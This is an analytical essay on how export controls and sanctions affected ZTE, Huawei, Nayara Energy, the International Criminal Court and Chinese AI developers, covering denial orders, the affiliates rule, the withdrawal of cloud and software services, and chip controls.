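ZTE had told the government in two letters, from November 2016 and July 2017, that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It was already on probation when it sent the second. On 2 February 2018 the bureau asked for details, including what each person had been paid. ZTE admitted on 6 March that the letters contained false statements. It had sent the promised reprimands only about a month after the bureau's request, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

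On 13 March 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave notice that it might activate the denial order. ZTE argued that it could not have lied on purpose, because it would not have risked a penalty that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending letters and cutting some bonuses. The bureau answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. It also rejected the milder option of collecting only the suspended $300 million, reasoning that the $892 million ZTE had already paid had not made it truthful. The order took effect on 15 April and was to last until March 2025.

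The deterrence model has difficulty explaining why the threat against ZTE failed, since the company stood to lose an enormous amount and gain very little by disobeying. One possible explanation is that the managers who made the decision were not weighing the company's interests. Disciplining colleagues was unpleasant for them personally, while shareholders and 80,000 employees bore most of the risk. The managers may also have thought that nobody would check.

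ZTE needed American components for its fibre-optic networks, and its phones used American chips and Google's Android operating system. On 6 May it asked the Commerce Department to suspend the ban, and on 9 May, 24 days after the order, it told investors that its main operations had ceased. It had enough cash to pay its debts but no supplier to buy from. A parts buyer quoted in *China's ZTE teeters as US ban hits operations* (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018) said that ZTE had stopped making anything with a chip in it. Prices for the ZTE goods still on the market had risen by 50 percent or more.

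### What ZTE gave up to get its supplies back

On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". ZTE signed a new settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security on 7 June, and the bureau approved it the next day. The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* required ZTE to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank. With the $361 million ZTE had paid in 2017, this brought the bureau's own penalty to $1.761 billion.

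ZTE also had to replace both companies' entire boards within 30 days and dismiss every executive at or above the rank of senior vice president, along with anyone else responsible for the violations or the false letters. The agreement barred ZTE from rehiring them.

ZTE had to pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by the bureau, who would work inside the company for ten years with at least six staff. The coordinator had access to all personnel and records relevant to export controls and reported equally to the bureau and to ZTE's board and chief executive. American officials could carry out checks in China on how ZTE used controlled goods, and ZTE had to keep the records required by export rules accessible to the United States. ZTE also gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court.

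The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the ban on 13 July, after 89 days, once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and arranged the escrow. But its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) left the rest of the settlement in place, including a new ten-year denial order that the bureau can activate if ZTE breaks the terms before June 2028. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

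ZTE's revenue fell 21 percent in 2018, to 85.5 billion yuan, and it lost almost 7 billion yuan. ZTE blamed the loss mainly on the $1 billion fine, according to China Daily's *ZTE reports revenue decline in 2018* (2019). The fine was worth about 6.7 billion yuan, which fits the size of the loss. But ZTE had made a profit of 4.6 billion yuan the year before, so its result worsened by about 11.5 billion yuan, much more than the fine. The fall in revenue is a better sign of the ban's own effect, since a fine doesn't reduce sales. *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light* reports that ZTE was profitable again by the third quarter.

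ZTE got its suppliers back, but it did not recover its own standing as a supplier in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, later listed ZTE among the companies whose equipment it considers a security risk. In August 2026 the commission proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company a total of $188,000 for failing to disclose all their corporate identities (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K*).

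### Did a presidential bargain rescue ZTE?

ZTE's quick return may have been due more to Trump than to the sanction itself. The April order contained no conditions for lifting it early. Trump intervened against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), saying that China was losing too many jobs. He was also negotiating with China over trade, and Cheng Xiaohe, an international relations professor in Beijing, told Zhang and Mcmorrow that Washington was using ZTE to force compromises. Many in Congress objected to the rescue, and the Senate voted in June to restore the ban, but the final defence bill dropped that provision.

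The bureau's reasoning supports this view. In April it had said that more fines were unlikely to reform ZTE. The June settlement included a very large fine, but it also removed the managers responsible and placed American monitors in the company, neither of which the bureau had obtained in 2017. These terms addressed its complaint that it could not trust what ZTE said. The bureau had also allowed ZTE to submit further evidence after the April order, so a settlement might have been possible without Trump.

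The president probably decided that ZTE would get an offer, and soon. ZTE accepted such harsh terms because of the ban, since it might not have survived without supplies if it had refused. A company that matters less to its home government could face the same ban and get no offer.

### Huawei's listing and the tightening of 2020

Huawei was much larger, with revenue of 721 billion yuan ($105 billion) in 2018, up 19.5 percent from 2017, according to Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019). In January 2019 American prosecutors unsealed charges that it had deceived banks about its business in Iran and violated the embargo. The Commerce Department cited those charges when it added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List in May.

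The restrictions had important gaps in their first year. A temporary general licence allowed suppliers to support existing networks and phones until August 2020. American chip companies also found they could lawfully supply some products from factories abroad. Some other companies stopped supplying Huawei and later decided they had been too cautious. The British chip designer Arm, for example, suspended work in May 2019 but concluded by October that its main designs were of British origin and outside the ban.

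Losing Google hurt Huawei more. Google could no longer supply its app store, maps and other services for new Huawei phones, which made the phones much less attractive in Europe. Chinese buyers were hardly affected, because Google's services were already unavailable in China. Huawei sold more phones there, and its total revenue kept growing.

The government then targeted the chips Huawei designed itself. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its phone processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the most advanced ones. In May 2020 the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, if the factory making them used American equipment. Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by someone else, so in August the bureau extended the rule to those too. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September, when the May rule's 120-day grace period for chips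 already in production ended.

Huawei had prepared for this. Its inventories of parts and finished goods grew by 73 percent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, and it placed large orders with TSMC in the months before the deadline. The US government also continued to license some sales. It let Qualcomm supply phone chips for 4G networks, for example, but not for the newer 5G networks.

A recent penalty against the German company Bosch shows how the rule applies to companies outside the United States. Despite its large legal resources, Bosch missed or misread the rule for four years. Between September 2020 and September 2024, it shipped about $72 million of software and foreign-made mobile phone sensors to Huawei without the required licence. Bosch reported the shipments itself and agreed to pay the bureau $36 million, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments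 to Huawei* (2026). The Justice Department decided not to prosecute, as Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports.

### Huawei's losses and its return

Huawei's results show the effect of losing chips more clearly than the effect of the original listing. The revenue figures below are Huawei's own. The phone figures are market researchers' estimates, which cover the whole world until 2022 and only China after that.

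| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Phones shipped (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 206 |
| 2019 | 859 | 241 |
| 2020 | 891 | 189 |
| 2021 | 637 | About 35 |
| 2022 | 642 | Under 35 |
| 2023 | 704 | About 34 (China) |
| 2024 | 862 | About 46 (China) |
| 2025 | About 881 | About 47 (China) |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and phones and other consumer products accounted for more than nine-tenths of the fall. Part of the collapse in phone shipments came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020, because the earlier figures include Honor phones. But Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get parts for it, so the cut-off also caused much of that loss. Several governments began excluding Huawei from their 5G networks in the same years, but that would have affected its network business more than its phones.

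In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last deliveries, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that HiSilicon had designed and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made. The processor was less advanced than Huawei's best chip of 2020, which TSMC had made with a 5-nanometre process. SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, which fits fewer transistors into the same area. SMIC also lacked the newest lithography machines and had to expose each wafer more times, which raises costs and tends to produce more faulty chips. But the phone worked well enough for Chinese customers to buy it in large numbers.

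The US government responded with more restrictions. In May 2024 it revoked some of the licences that still let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. In December it added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, to make it harder for Chinese factories to do what SMIC had done. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that China was responding to the existing controls by building alternative factories and financing its own equipment makers.

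Huawei's revenue was $126 billion in 2025, nearly back to its 2020 peak, and its net profit was $9.7 billion, according to Zawya's *Huawei invests $27.5bln in R&D in 2025, representing 21.8% of annual revenue*. Huawei spent 21.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, up from 14.1 percent in 2018. Some of that increase went into new businesses such as cars and AI, but a good part must have gone to replacing American chips and software.

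Huawei is now the largest phone seller in China. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 21.1 percent of the market, ahead of Apple with 17.8 percent, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Smartphone Shipments Decline YoY in Q3*. Huawei's shipments grew 17.3 percent to about 12 million phones, while the whole market shrank 15.4 percent. The research firm IDC credits Huawei's wide range of models and relatively moderate price rises, according to the Russian-language *Huawei возглавила рынок смартфонов и сильно отрывается от конкурентов в Китае* (2026). Overseas, Huawei has never recovered the phone business it had in 2019, and new phones without Google's services would remain hard to sell there even with better chips.

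On 24 November 2026, more than seven years after the listing, a three-month criminal trial ended with a federal jury in New York convicting Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating the sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). American law lets the Commerce Department deny export privileges for up to ten years to a company convicted of sanctions violations. Such an order would end any sales the Entity List still permits, but Huawei would already have spent years learning to do without them.

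### Why ZTE complied and Huawei substituted

The United States gave ZTE humiliating demands that it could meet, with specific dates and amounts, and ZTE knew that supplies would resume once it had paid. Huawei never received a comparable offer. Trump suggested in 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, but his government also called the company a security threat, and no fine or change of managers would settle that concern. If the purpose was to keep advanced chips from Huawei, the policy resembled what Pape calls a strategic embargo. It delayed Huawei by about three years.

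Huawei might have refused an offer anyway. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Japanese reporters days after the listing that Huawei would not follow ZTE in changing its management or accepting monitors at American request. He could take that position because Huawei still had chips. ZTE had only 24 days between the order and the halt, while Huawei had 16 months between its listing and the end of TSMC's deliveries, and a stockpile to use after that. In the deterrence model, the gradual tightening gave Huawei time to reduce its monthly losses before they became severe.

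Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, had also designed phone processors for years, whereas ZTE bought most of its processors from American companies. Design skill did not help much in 2021, when no advanced factory could take Huawei's orders, but Huawei had a design ready to adapt once SMIC could make the chip. Huawei's profitable network business also paid for research while phone sales collapsed.

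Beijing supported both companies. For ZTE, Xi appealed directly to Trump. For Huawei, the more useful help was money for China's chip industry, including a state investment fund of about 200 billion yuan set up in 2019 and another of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The ZTE case probably made the Huawei case harder for the United States. Zhang and Mcmorrow reported that during ZTE's shutdown, Xi told scientists that China must rely on itself for core technologies, and that officials confirmed they were raising a large new chip fund. Huawei's managers also saw what happened to ZTE, a year before the United States listed their company.

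Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The legal tool may have been decisive, because the denial order against ZTE took effect at once and allowed no licences. If the government had issued one against Huawei in May 2019, before the largest TSMC orders, Huawei would have had a much smaller stockpile and perhaps a stronger reason to negotiate. But Huawei would still have received its foreign-made chips, because the foreign direct product rule did not yet cover them.

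### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

An Entity List entry traditionally covered only the companies it named. A separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless officials listed it too, so the bureau had named 152 Huawei affiliates by August 2020. A listed company could also set up a new subsidiary faster than officials could find and list it.

On 29 September 2025 the bureau issued a rule to close this gap. It automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30 and 20 percent together reach the threshold. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the factory is restricted too. Control through board seats or management rights does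 not count by itself, and American companies are exempt.

If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner facing them holds the smaller stake. A foreign direct product rule can therefore pass from a parent to its affiliate. Checking a customer's name against a list would no longer be enough. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

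The rule was in force for about six weeks. At a summit in Busan on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The notice in the Federal Register suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and provided for it to return automatically the next day.

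The rule did not return on that date. In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, and on 5 November the bureau extended the suspension to match, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports. The bureau did not change the rule's text. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says the requirements will return after 10 January unless the bureau acts again. China controls most of the world's rare earth processing and can threaten to cut off supplies, so the bureau's decision is likely to depend at least as much on the trade talks as on how listed companies use their subsidiaries.

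## Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court: cloud and software services withdrawn

Software suppliers keep more control over their product after a sale than machine manufacturers usually do, because customers need working accounts, regular updates and often the supplier's own servers. After the EU sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy over its Russian ownership, the company lost Microsoft's services for a few days in July 2025 and the German company SAP's support for almost fourteen months. The United States has had sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague since February 2025 and on the court itself since October 2026. American companies may still supply the court with software, but only under a licence that the US government can withdraw.

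### Microsoft's brief suspension of Nayara

Nayara runs more than 6,000 petrol stations and a refinery in Gujarat that can process 20 million tonnes of oil a year. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list because the refinery brought the Russian state substantial revenue, as Gulati (2026) explains in *Navigating Foreign Sanctions*. The listing froze Nayara's assets in the EU and prohibited people and companies bound by EU law from giving it money or "economic resources", which means assets of any kind that Nayara could use to obtain money, goods or services. The definition doesn't mention email accounts or software updates, so each supplier had to judge what it could still provide.

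Microsoft cut off Nayara's Outlook email, Teams messaging and access to data stored in Microsoft's cloud. NewsDrum's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* dates this to Monday 28 July, while *The Nayara Problem* (readprecedent, 2026) gives 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because Nayara's lawyers were already in court on the 28th. They asked for an order to keep the services running while the case continued, and no one appeared for Microsoft that day (Delhi High Court, 2025).

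Nayara switched to an email service from the Indian company Rediff, which let staff write to one another but couldn't recover their old messages, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi HC allows Nayara Energy to reapproach Court*. Microsoft restored all its services on the morning of 30 July, shortly before the next hearing. It said it was talking to the EU about continuing service, but did not explain why it had suspended Nayara or why it resumed. Nayara withdrew its suit, and the court allowed it to return if the problem recurred.

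According to Mint's *Nayara Energy withdraws lawsuit against Microsoft after restoration of services*, Nayara had argued that EU sanctions did not bind an American corporation serving an Indian customer. The argument was plausible but incomplete, because EU sanctions also cover any business that a foreign company does partly within the EU. The court never had to decide whether Microsoft's service to Nayara counted as such business.

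### Fourteen months without SAP's support

SAP sells software that large companies use to run their finances, purchasing, maintenance and payroll. Nayara had adapted SAP's system to its own operations over 18 years and called it the company's "central nervous system", according to Business Standard's *Nayara suit against SAP over software service halt*. On 24 July 2025, SAP's Indian subsidiary blocked Nayara from its support portal, so Nayara could no longer download updates and security fixes, obtain new licence keys or get help from SAP's engineers.

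Nayara kept the software it had already installed, so the damage came more slowly than when Microsoft withdrew its cloud services. Nayara's monthly loss, which the deterrence model treats as constant, probably rose as security flaws went unfixed and tax rules changed. That gave it a growing reason to settle or sue.

On 23 September 2025, the day after India's new goods and services tax rates took effect, Nayara's lawyers told the Delhi High Court that the company could not issue invoices because SAP had blocked the update it needed. SAP's lawyer answered that SAP had not yet released such an update to any customer, and that its officials would end up in a German jail if they restored the service, according to Outlook Business's *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*. The judge refused to order immediate relief before SAP had replied in full, and the case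 took another year.

Nayara had no quick substitute for SAP. According to Mint's *What the Nayara vs SAP ruling means for Indian contracts*, it told the court that other companies could not service SAP's proprietary software, and that a new system would take years and cost billions of rupees. Nayara had an interest in making replacement sound hard, but large companies often need years to replace such systems, even when the old supplier cooperates.

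The refinery kept operating throughout. Reuters reported in 2025 that the refinery had cut its output and was relying almost entirely on Russian crude, after suppliers in Iraq and Saudi Arabia stopped selling to it. Shippers and banks had also become wary of Nayara, so the loss of software support can't explain the full drop in output. If the EU hoped to separate Nayara from Russia, the immediate effect was to make it more dependent on Russian crude.

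### Why the Delhi High Court ordered SAP to resume

SAP argued that its Indian subsidiary could not provide support alone. The service ran through servers belonging to the German parent, SAP SE, which risked prosecution under German law if it helped a listed company. EU law also requires European companies to use their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. SAP India therefore claimed that the sanctions had made the contract impossible to perform, and submitted expert legal opinion in support. It also complained that Nayara had concealed that it was separately asking an EU court to annul the listing.

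On 21 September 2026 Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP India to restore the support that Nayara had received before the suspension. He began with the contracts, which chose Indian law and provided that it would prevail over conflicting foreign law. Indian courts treat foreign law as a fact that a party must prove, usually through qualified experts. SAP had not properly established its experts' qualifications or produced enough official guidance, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-Border Sanctions, Domestic Contracts* (2026). The court therefore could not assume that EU law prohibited the service.

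The judge also found that SAP had not shown that performing the contracts was impossible. The contracts did not require support to come from Germany, and SAP offered support worldwide. Providing it from another location might cost more, but Indian law does not excuse a company from its obligations merely because they have become expensive or difficult. As Gulati reports, the judge held that a threat to prosecute the German parent did not make it impossible for the Indian subsidiary to meet its obligations.

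One of the agreements contained a sanctions clause, but it covered only certain modules from other companies, required notice, and applied to sanctions lasting at least six months. The judge refused to extend it to SAP's general support. Other clauses gave SAP more time to perform if something outside its control interfered, but did not let it suspend the service indefinitely.

Nayara's importance to India also weighed in its favour. The judge called uninterrupted technical support "absolutely essential" for infrastructure of this scale, according to Mint's *SAP India challenges order to restore software services to Nayara Energy*. He said the refinery met about 8 percent of India's energy needs. That figure is probably too high, because Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and the country gets much of its energy from coal. Still, a failure at the refinery could disrupt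 fuel supplies. SAP India would lose comparatively little by resuming support, unless Germany prosecuted its parent company.

The weakest part of the ruling is its answer to that danger. The judge observed that his order applied only to SAP India, but the German parent develops the software and would probably have to cooperate if the service were lawfully provided through another country. The parent could then face the charge that SAP described. The ruling is provisional, however, and SAP can still prove at trial that EU law prohibits every practical way of providing the service.

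SAP appealed. Two judges declined to suspend the order and told SAP to continue the service until the next hearing on 11 January 2027, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026). The judges' wording suggests that support had already resumed.

Reports that SAP then obtained German and EU approvals are unconfirmed. They are hard to reconcile with SAP's argument on appeal that its parent could get into trouble under European rules. An approval could have come later, since EU law lets national authorities permit some dealings with sanctioned companies, and the judges left SAP free to return to court if circumstances changed. If SAP did get permission, it could obey the Indian court without breaking European law, and the case would be weaker evidence that a local court can defeat a foreign sanction.

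Suppliers can also avoid the problem by writing clearer sanctions clauses into new contracts. The Legal 500 contrasts Nayara's case with one in Gauhati, in north-eastern India, where a bank had refused to process a transaction linked to Iran. The court agreed that foreign sanctions were not Indian law but declined to intervene, because the banking documents expressly included American and EU sanctions. The Nayara ruling therefore helps companies with old or loosely written contracts more than those signing new ones. An Indian customer with no good alternative to SAP may have to accept a clause that includes foreign sanctions.

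### Sanctions on the court's prosecutor and judges

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States has never joined it and denies its authority over Americans. Israel is not a member either, and in November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order authorising sanctions on people who help the court investigate or prosecute Americans or citizens of US allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction.

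The United States first designated the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. It added four judges in June 2025, two more judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, and three Palestinian human rights organisations in September. By early October 2026 it had sanctioned 17 people under the order, according to the State Department.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. It also reported that his British bank accounts had been blocked. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, but said this resulted from a process in which it had been in contact with the court. The AP's report and Microsoft's reply could both be true if the court kept its service while Khan lost his account. It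 remains unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's.

Sanctioned judges lost more than email. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that her credit cards had stopped working and that Amazon's voice assistant no longer responded to her. American companies had good legal reason to stop serving people their government had sanctioned. Guillou said some banks outside the United States were also closing accounts. American law does not generally forbid a European bank from handling a judge's euro salary, so closing the account is overcompliance unless the bank has an American connection that creates a real risk.

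The ICC prepared for wider sanctions. In 2025 it paid staff salaries for the rest of the year in advance, in case banks stopped serving it. That October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs for email, documents, file storage and video calls. Zendis, a company owned by the German government, assembles and maintains openDesk. Anyone may run open-source programs, so the court could keep using them on its own or rented European servers even if a supplier withdrew.

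The change covered about 1,800 workstations, according to German press reports, and an organisation can switch software on that many much faster than Nayara could replace SAP. But the court needs more than office software. In 2023 the prosecutor's office introduced a system that relied on Microsoft's cloud to receive and analyse evidence. Moving such a system means transferring large amounts of sensitive data without losing any of it or the record of who has handled it.

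### The designation of the court itself

On 9 October 2026 the United States designated the ICC as an institution. This blocked any property it had in the United States or in the hands of Americans, and prohibited Americans from dealing with it without a licence. The Treasury issued four general licences the same day, which The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes in detail:

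| General licence | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maintaining or winding down the court's operations, including member states' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance | 7 April 2027 |
| 14 | Internet and telecommunications services, business software, cybersecurity, data storage and cloud services | No stated date |
| 15 | Pension payments | No stated date |
| 16 | The detention, health and welfare of nine named detainees | No stated date |

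General Licence 13 lasts 180 days, which the State Department says will give the court's member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The department says it may adjust the licence depending on their efforts, according to Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

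General Licence 14 lets American companies keep providing the court's email and cloud storage after 7 April. It does not cover services to judges, prosecutors or organisations that the United States has sanctioned separately, and export controls still apply. A cloud company that serves the court may therefore have to exclude some of the people who run it. The licence does not require companies to serve the court, and the Treasury can revoke it, as it revoked the temporary licence for Iranian oil in 2026.

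If General Licence 13 lapses and General Licence 14 remains, the court could keep much of its software but struggle to pay its staff. Member states might pay their contributions in euros between European banks, without the money passing through the United States, but those banks would still have to decide whether the payments put their access to dollars at risk. Landlords and insurers would face similar decisions, so losing access to banks is probably a greater danger to the court than losing Microsoft.

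In September 2026 the Russian state news agency TASS quoted a lawyer who claimed that Microsoft had ended its work with the ICC. No other evidence has confirmed this. If it did, Microsoft acted before the United States had sanctioned the court itself. The Treasury's licence for cloud services the following month suggests that officials expected some American companies to keep serving the court, though not necessarily Microsoft.

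The deadline lets the United States bargain while its leverage is greatest, but it also gives the court six months to find other suppliers. The demands are harder to meet than those the United States made of ZTE in 2018, because it has not published a list of steps that would end the sanctions. Member states can't tell the judges how to decide a case. They could amend the court's founding treaty, but most changes need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, which would take far longer than 180 days.

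The court promised to continue its work. Canada, Japan, Britain and five EU countries issued a joint statement supporting it, and Belgium called for the EU to extend its blocking statute to the American sanctions. Extending the statute might give suppliers that want to keep serving the court the legal reason they need, but it did not stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks in 2018.

### Providers caught between two governments

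SAP and Microsoft both risked punishment by one government for continuing a service and by another for ending it. German prosecutors might charge SAP's officials if it supported Nayara, and the Delhi court could hold its subsidiary in contempt if it refused after September 2026. Refusing had carried little immediate risk in India before the ruling, so SAP's decision to obey European law as it understood it is unsurprising. Microsoft had less to fear from Germany and perhaps more to lose in India, where it has a large business, which may be why it gave way much sooner.

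A cloud company can stop a service within minutes, but courts take weeks or months to decide whether it should have. The delay favours the government that imposes the sanction. Anupam Shukla, a lawyer quoted by Mint, compared a compliance decision made in Brussels or Washington to a "kill switch" on Indian infrastructure, because no Indian regulator or court is involved until after the damage is done. Nayara got its Microsoft account back within days but took almost fourteen months to win an order against SAP.

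Small suppliers are more likely than large ones to stop working for the ICC. Suppose a translation agency in the Netherlands earns €30,000 a year in profit from the court. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the work will make it lose its bank account or its American customers, which would cost it €5 million. The expected loss of €50,000 exceeds the profit, so the agency drops the court even though the work is probably lawful. A lawyer could check the general licences and perhaps lower the risk, but the advice might cost more than the agency earns from the contract.

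The agency's fear would have some basis. A company outside the United States can face penalties if it causes an American company to break the sanctions, for instance by sending a payment through an American bank, as The National Law Review explains. It can also be sanctioned itself for materially supporting a sanctioned body. Broad licences reduce these risks, but a supplier has to know about them and trust that they will last. A licence that expires in six months gives it little reason to sign a new contract with the court.

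### What European governments have bought instead

Khan's loss of email access gave European officials a simple example of their dependence on American companies. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European providers had about 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. A government that uses one of these American services could lose access if the United States sanctioned it, though this has never happened to an EU government.

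Several public bodies have since moved to software they can control more easily. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source email. By December it had also replaced Microsoft Office on almost 80 percent of its computers outside the tax administration. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of about €9 million. Austria's armed forces moved about 16,000 computers to LibreOffice, an open-source alternative to Microsoft Office.

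France announced in January 2026 that government departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with Visio, a state-developed video service, by 2027. Visio already had about 40,000 regular users, and the government expected to save €1 million a year for every 100,000 people who switched. The European Commission opened a tender in October 2025 for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years and scored bidders partly on how well they could resist foreign control.

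The ICC sanctions did not cause all of this. Schleswig-Holstein chose to leave Microsoft in 2024, and Austria's army began planning its move several years earlier. Cost, privacy and tension with the Trump administration over trade and Greenland also mattered. The ICC case probably made such projects easier to defend, because officials could point to an institution in Europe whose prosecutor had lost his account.

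The purchases are also small compared with what governments still spend on American software. The Commission's tender amounts to about €30 million a year. In late 2025 the German state of Bavaria was planning a contract with Microsoft that press reports valued at nearly €1 billion over five years, or about €200 million a year. Staff already know Microsoft's software, it works with many other programs, and replacing it means retraining people and converting old files.

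American companies have tried to keep European customers by promising more protection. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would arrange for European partners to continue them if it lost. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with local management and staff. These arrangements could keep a service running for a while, but an American parent would still have to obey a valid sanctions order. A German or French provider avoids that risk, but it can also cut off a customer when its own government imposes the sanctions, as Nayara found with SAP.

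## Chinese AI developers: controls on chips, then on rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad. It can do this because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and because the foreign direct product rule covers chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. The US government justifies the controls mainly on military grounds, but the controls apply to every company headquartered in China, including those with no military business. Chinese companies' access to advanced chips has shrunk over four years, with several reversals. Chinese developers have made do with weaker Nvidia chips, smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's chips.

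### From limits on chips to limits on companies

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell chips to China if they combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections waste much of the chips' processing power. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower connections. It later sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100.

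The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. The new test dropped connection speed and added performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The bureau also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because buyers had been routing chips to China through other countries.

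The bureau measures a chip's processing power as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, which it handles half as fast. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, and a chip with high performance for its area can need one at a lower TPP.

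Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Without this rule, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in Singapore and bought the chips there.

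### Why renting stayed open

A Chinese developer could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the developer. Export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip stays where it is while the customer sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results. The bureau had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

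The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not state whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company owned and a Chinese company used. Most of the industry assumed that it did not cover them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a much broader approach, which would have made renting matter less by letting fewer chips reach the countries that rented them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Eighteen close US partners would have had easy access to chips, while most other countries would have faced limits on chip imports. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial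 Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Chip companies and several allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau instead issued a warning, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. If a data centre trained models for Chinese companies, its suppliers had to treat this as a red flag that the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges a supplier to investigate before selling but does not ban the sale.

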